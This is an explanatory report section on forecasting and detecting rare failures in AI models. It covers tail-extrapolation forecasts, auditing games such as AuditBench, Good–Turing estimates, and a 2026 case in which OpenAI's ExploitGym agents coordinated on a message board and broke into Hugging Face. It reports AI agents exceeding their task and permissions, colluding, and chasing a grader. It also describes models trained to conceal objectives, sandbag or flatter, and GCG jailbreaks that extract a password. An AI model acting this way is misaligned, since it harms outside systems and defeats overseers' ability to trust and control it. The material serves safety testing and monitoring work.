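### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

Even a perfect line wouldn't predict the exact worst-query risk, because the worst query in a deployment depends partly on luck. The line gives the score that 1 query in n reaches. In about 63% of deployments with n random queries, at least one query would exceed that score, so a perfect line would underestimate the worst-query risk. In the misuse tests, the fitted line underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, so its forecasts were generally too high.

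Schwarzer and Niekum show that the fitting procedure causes some of this. Even if the tail (the upper end of the distribution of scores) is perfectly straight, the forecasts are too high. With ten points and a deployment ten times the size of the test set, the average forecast equals the worst score expected from a deployment 2.2 times as large. Part of the reason is that the method plots the highest of 1,000 scores as if 1 query in 1,000 reached it, when on average that score is well above the level that 1 in 1,000 reaches. The tenth-highest score is plotted much closer to its proper place, so the fitted line tilts towards higher scores.

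For safety, this bias is in the better direction, but the shape of the tail can increase or reverse it. Scores that follow a bell curve have Gumbel-type maxima, yet their tail bends downwards and never becomes straight. If a tester draws a straight line through the exact scores that 1 query in 100 and 1 query in 1,000 reach, her forecast for 1 in 100,000 will be the score for about 1 in 520,000. The error grows as she extrapolates further, and her forecast for 1 in a million will be the score for about 1 in 27 million.

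To see what real tails look like, Schwarzer and Niekum scored several hundred thousand WildChat conversations on different measures, including reply length and toxicity as rated by a classifier. They then extrapolated from 5,000 conversations to 50,000. For toxicity, the average overestimate was about three times what the fitting procedure alone would cause, probably because the scores were close to an upper limit that the fitted line didn't account for. For a measure of how improbable the whole reply was, the average forecast was too low. A developer therefore can't correct every forecast by the same amount.

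### A failure mode that the test set misses

Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also suggests how the method can fail, since many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and this drop can't be detected from readings taken above it.

For the dosing assistant, such a layer could be a phrase from an old prescription form that occurs in 1 query in 10,000 and always leads to a dangerous dose. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, and the other queries behave as in the worked forecast, the tester will predict a worst-query risk of 13% for 100,000 queries. The true risk is almost certainly 100%, because about ten of those queries will contain the phrase.

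According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the method gives dangerously low forecasts mainly when a failure mode is common enough to appear in the deployment but too rare to appear in the test set. The test scores can still lie on a perfectly straight line, so a good fit doesn't rule out such a failure mode.

In the trigger deployment, where 1 query in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do, the method usually can't be used. Nearly all test sets of 1,000 queries would contain only queries with an elicitation probability of zero, which have no finite score. The method needs many queries with small but measurable risks that come from the same failure modes that will matter in deployment.

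### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that forecasts become more accurate. Their training procedure repeatedly divides a pool of queries at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set, fits the line to the test set and compares its forecasts with the highest scores in the deployment set. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the *forecastability loss*, which is the sum, over those high-scoring deployment queries, of

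weight × (forecast score − actual score)².

Used alone, this training can make a model worse, because when a forecast is too high, making the model fail more often also makes the forecast accurate. In one illustration, the target model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast chance that the worst prompt would extract the password was about 35%, and the true chance was 93%. After training, the forecast was 97.8% and the true chance was 98.3%. The forecast had become accurate because the password was almost certain to leak. The researchers therefore block the parts of each adjustment that would raise a query's risk.

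The main experiment used the password task with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Most prompts were ordinary jailbreaks, but a few contained text optimised with GCG to extract the password. These were rare enough that the test set almost never contained one, but the deployment set almost always did. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold, which corresponds to an error nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary fine-tuning against leaks and correcting the forecast without changing the model each reduced the squared error less than 20-fold.

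Both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely, but the new method changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts over 100 times less. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid while avoiding traps. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, and ordinary training reduced it 15-fold. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the reductions rose to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

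Natural prompts proved more difficult. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained models on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, the models they checked could no longer answer ordinary questions and mostly produced asterisks. They don't count the improved forecasts from those models as evidence. A gentler version, which keeps each query's risk close to its original value, left the models working normally on 79 of 80 ordinary prompts. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and so the error itself by a factor of about 1.8.

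These experiments don't show that the method works for a failure mode nobody knows about. The passwords in the final test were new, but the training pool already contained prompts that GCG had optimised in the same way. Because adjustments that raise risk are blocked, the most direct way to correct a forecast that is too low is to make the model fail less on the prompts responsible. A developer without examples of the old prescription form can't train on them, so the forecast may stay too low.

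### How far the line can be trusted

Ten queries determine the whole forecast. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 13% to 8% if the riskiest query in 1,000 had a risk of 0.7% instead of 1%, and rise to 21% if it had a risk of 1.5%. Chance alone can change the highest risk by more than this. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the highest risk among 1,000 random queries would fall between about 0.5% and 3.6% in only roughly 70% of tests. Fitting ten points reduces the influence of the highest one, but the forecast still needs an error margin, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work.

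Using more points doesn't always improve the forecast, because the added points come from less extreme queries and may not fall on a straight line. When Schwarzer and Niekum increased the number of points from 10 to 500 on WildChat, the average overestimate for one of their scores grew about sixfold. For reply length, the forecasts went from too high to too low.

Another concern is how far the forecasts extrapolate. Jones and colleagues checked them over at most three powers of ten, since checking a forecast requires as many queries as the deployment. Forecasting one day of the dosing assistant's traffic from 1,000 queries spans three powers of ten. A year of its traffic would span more than five, and a day of ChatGPT's more than six. Jones and colleagues think forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation than they tested, but a bend too slight to notice over three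 powers of ten could matter a great deal over six, as the bell-curve example suggests.

These forecasts assume that queries in deployment have the same distribution as those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a partial remedy for cases where they don't. If the tester is confident that queries at every high level of risk will be at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, she can make the forecast for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 13% to 26%. The adjusted forecast is still not a guaranteed upper bound.

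The forecast can't account for an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker may send queries that the test distribution would almost never produce, so no reasonable multiplier covers them.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would help with gradual changes. The tester could measure 1,000 real queries from the assistant's traffic each day and refit the line. If a hospital adopted a form that put a dangerous phrase into 1 query in 1,000, she would have a 63% chance of sampling one on the first day. If the form put the phrase into only 1 query in a million, she would take nearly three years on average to sample one, and by then the assistant would have given about 1,000 dangerous doses.

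## Testing whether a method would have found the failure

Every method can miss a failure mode. A forecast, for example, can miss one that never appeared in the test set. When a search finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may be weak. The most direct way to find out is to plant a failure by training it into a copy of the model, then have a tester who doesn't know what it is try to find it.

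Suppose a colleague trains a copy of the dosing assistant to recommend ten times the right dose whenever a query mentions dialysis. If the tester's method can't find this, a clean result on the real assistant means little. To work out how much it means, she needs the share s of such failures that her method finds. If she thought beforehand that the real assistant had a 20% chance of containing one, then after a search that finds nothing the chance is

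0.2 × (1 − s) / [0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8].

A method that finds 36% of planted failures lowers the chance from 20% to 14%. One that finds 87% lowers it to 3%.

Measuring s requires many different planted failures. A method that finds ten out of ten planted failures could still miss up to 26% of failures of that kind, at 95% confidence.

Testers can also use planted failures to estimate roughly how many natural ones remain. If a tester finds 15 of 20 planted failures (75%) and 30 natural ones, and the natural ones are equally easy to find, there are about 40 natural failures in total, of which about ten are still hidden. The assumption that natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones is the weak point of both calculations.

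### Auditing games

Researchers call a blind search for a planted failure an *auditing game*. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave human teams a model trained to pursue and conceal an objective related to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams detected the objective. This shows that such a search can work, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%.

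A later game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

Auditing games with human teams are hard to scale because few teams are available, and a team that knows the answer can't play again with a different tool. AuditBench therefore replaces the teams with an auditing agent, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like.

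### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, flattering every user, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, one version learned from conversations that demonstrated it and another from 40,000 documents that described it. They then made two models from each version by training it not to confess. The milder training had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger training also penalised confessions. This gave 56 models.

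The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge model decided that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 times per set. These are some of the results:

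| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model writes many prompts that get the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many prompts and the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

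The advantage of the three best conditions came from the second model. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The agent never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Some tools made the agent worse. Agents that read summaries of Petri transcripts questioned the target only about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and many of their questions followed up Petri's own themes, such as self-preservation. They identified deference to users who are wrong more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 for chat alone, but identified excessive concern for animals less often, in 37 runs compared with 60. A tester with both tools would probably do best to use them in separate searches and pool the findings.

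Five tools that examine the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. AuditBench did not include a search of the training data, so its results can't be used to compare that method with red-teaming or tools that examine internals.

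The favouritism towards Anthropic staff was the behaviour most like a rare failure, because few users would supply its trigger. Chat alone seldom exposed it, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the target had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Having the model write the user's side would be worth trying on the dosing assistant too, although a trigger it learned by accident might be much less prominent in what it writes.

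The scoring behind these success rates is lenient because it does not penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses, each of which someone would have to investigate in a real audit. A list of ten common faults could also include flattery by luck.

The averages also hide how much harder some behaviours are to find than others. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, ten runs would find the behaviour 99% of the time. But on one model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 run of 16. At that rate, ten runs would find the behaviour only 48% of the time. Repeating a search therefore mostly finds the easy failures again. Because behaviours vary this much and the 896 runs per tool cover only 14 of them, the runs are weaker evidence about new failures than their number suggests.

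### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

How the researchers planted a behaviour affected how easy it was to find. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups contained the same 14 behaviours. Raw text continuation reached 86.6% on the easiest group, which was trained on documents. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. So a tool may score well because it picks up traces of the planting, which natural failures don't have.

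Failures planted by narrow fine-tuning could be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, while a fault that arises throughout training may be spread more widely.

In another respect, they may be too hard. The AuditBench models were trained to conceal what they do, but a dosing assistant that confuses pounds with kilograms has no such training, so anyone who asks the right question will see the error.

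For rare failures, the biggest difference is frequency. To confirm that each behaviour was present, the researchers tried 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, and every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. A behaviour that is visible in 50 targeted scenarios is far more frequent than a failure that occurs once in 100,000 attempts at the same question. AuditBench therefore tests whether an auditor thinks of the right subject, but it provides little evidence about failures that stay rare even when she tests that subject.

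A tester who wants to know how well a method finds rare failures should plant failures at several levels of rarity. She could train some copies of the assistant to fail on phrases that occur in 1 query in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and other copies to fail on common queries, but with equally low probability. The level of rarity at which the method stops finding failures is a better guide to its performance than a single success rate.

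A researcher can also test a method on natural failures that someone else discovered later. She gives the version of the model from before the fix to a team that hasn't heard of the failure, and sees whether the team finds it. These failures are realistic, but because somebody managed to find them, they may be easier to find than the ones nobody has found.

### The Good–Turing estimate

A tester can check a method by planting failures in a model and seeing whether the method finds them. She can also use the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the failures she has already collected to estimate what share of future failures will belong to modes she hasn't seen.

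Suppose she samples the assistant's real traffic until she has 200 failures, and sorts them into modes. Twelve of the modes contain exactly one failure. The estimate is

12 / 200 = 6%.

We can see why by setting aside each of the 200 failures in turn and checking whether its mode appears among the other 199. It doesn't for the 12 single cases, so 6% of the failures would have shown a new mode. The next failure should show a new mode about equally often.

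The algebra is short. If mode j accounts for a share pⱼ of all failures, N independent failures miss it with probability (1 − pⱼ)^N. The expected share of failures in unseen modes is therefore

Σ pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)^N.

The expected number of modes seen exactly once, divided by N, is

Σ pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)^(N − 1).

The two differ only in the exponent, so for a large sample they are almost equal.

The estimate has a standard error of about √(n₁ + 2n₂)/N, where n₁ is the number of modes seen once and n₂ the number seen twice. If eight modes appeared twice, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, and the true share could easily be 2% or 11%.

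At 100 dangerous doses a day, 6% means about six a day from modes nobody has described. They could come from one mode or from hundreds, and the estimate doesn't measure their severity. If no mode had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but that wouldn't prove the list complete, because a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing a mode that makes up 1% of all failures.

The calculation requires failures drawn independently from the distribution of interest, so it doesn't work for failures from red-teaming. If a red team finds one trick and repeats it 200 times, no mode has a single case, and the estimate is 0%. If the team instead finds 200 tricks and moves on after using each one once, every mode has a single case, and the estimate is 100%. Both estimates reflect how the team works, not the assistant's users. Quality-diversity search has the same problem because it keeps one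 example of each kind of failure.

The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the failures into modes. It falls to zero if she decides that the 12 single cases are all "unit errors", a mode she has seen many times, and approaches 100% if she treats every drug and every wording as a separate mode. She should write the rules for dividing the failures before she sees them, and it helps to report the estimate for both a coarse and a fine division.

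Clustering software can determine a tester's estimate without her noticing. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 5 never returns a cluster with one member, so if she counts only its clusters, she will find no single-member modes and her estimate will always be zero. She would have to read the failures it labels as noise and decide which are modes of their own.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Even a correct Good–Turing estimate applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion depended on a combination of conditions that doesn't occur in tests of a single agent.

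The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them and warns that this analysis probably contains errors, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

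In its technical report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages between agents. The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is strong. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

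A test that ended after a few hours would also have missed the intrusion, though it would have recorded some cheating. Many agents ran for days, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. The first message on the main board dates from the night of 8 July, and the attack accelerated on 11 July.

Messages then spread the behaviour. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

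The usual formulas leave out how agents affect each other, which can matter more as the number of agents grows. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A test of 100 agents then has a 1% chance of producing a board, and a run of 30,000 has a 95% chance. If the agents worked alone, about three in the larger run would misbehave. But once a board exists, other agents can find it, and the number misbehaving can rise to hundreds. Multiplying the failure rate of isolated agents by the size of the run would badly underestimate that number.

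The failure also depended on the agents' mistaken belief that the grader would check how they had got their answers, which would have been hard to guess. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce answers that would have earned full marks, but they kept going because of this belief. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. A tester who looked only for agents stealing answers could have missed the motive that METR describes.

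### What earlier tests had covered

Several of these conditions had already occurred together by accident. OpenAI's investigation found that agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, often after receiving tasks they couldn't complete. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run with a similar board, and they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

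Planned tests seem to have covered much less. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents are supposed to be isolated from each other in most of OpenAI's training and evaluation. The company built only after the incident an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and it plans more evaluations of interacting agents.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar gap, in which limited internal use of a long-running model produced new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into new tests.

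In preliminary experiments with the new ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI also found that its production software and instructions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer than in the research setting. A developer who tested only the production setting could therefore need over 100 times as many runs to see the same number of attempts, and would learn little about the risk from models in its own laboratory.

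### Which methods could have reached it

The most practical method would have been to read the runs OpenAI already had, which is direct sampling with a monitor as the judge. Nobody would have had to imagine the intrusion, because agents were already writing to each other in May. Clustering the flagged transcripts might have shown that these messages were a recurring pattern. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring in its investigation. If the current monitor benefited from that work, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

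Auditing agents could have tested parts of the failure. For example, a Petri seed could have instructed the auditor to give the target model an impossible task and an invented note from another agent, to test whether the target would follow the note. This would have measured how readily the model adopts an unfamiliar agent's goals. It would not have reproduced several days of work by hundreds of agents, and someone would first have had to think of the note.

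Adaptive stress testing could in principle have searched for the combination by treating unsolvable tasks, missing files and messages from other agents as disturbances, each with a realistic probability. Since unsolvable tasks made up perhaps a fifth of the benchmark, a search that favours likely disturbances would have tried them early. The simulator is the obstacle because it would need many agents, shared services and long runs.

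Estimating the probability of such an event is much harder than finding one. Because the 1,200 agents influenced each other, the whole experiment counts as roughly one independent trial. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such experiments end in an intrusion, OpenAI would need about 300 with no intrusion, each with tens of thousands of agents. Importance sampling and amplified models are still largely untested on agents, and don't yet offer a way to avoid running so many experiments.

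Developers can test their monitoring with less effort by planting failures for it to catch. A tester could have a few agents in a sealed environment exchange forbidden messages, in forms that the monitor's designers haven't seen, then count how many the monitor reports and time how long the staff take to stop the run. The staff's response matters because OpenAI's staff received an alert in June and let the run continue, which a test that ended at the alert would have counted as a success.
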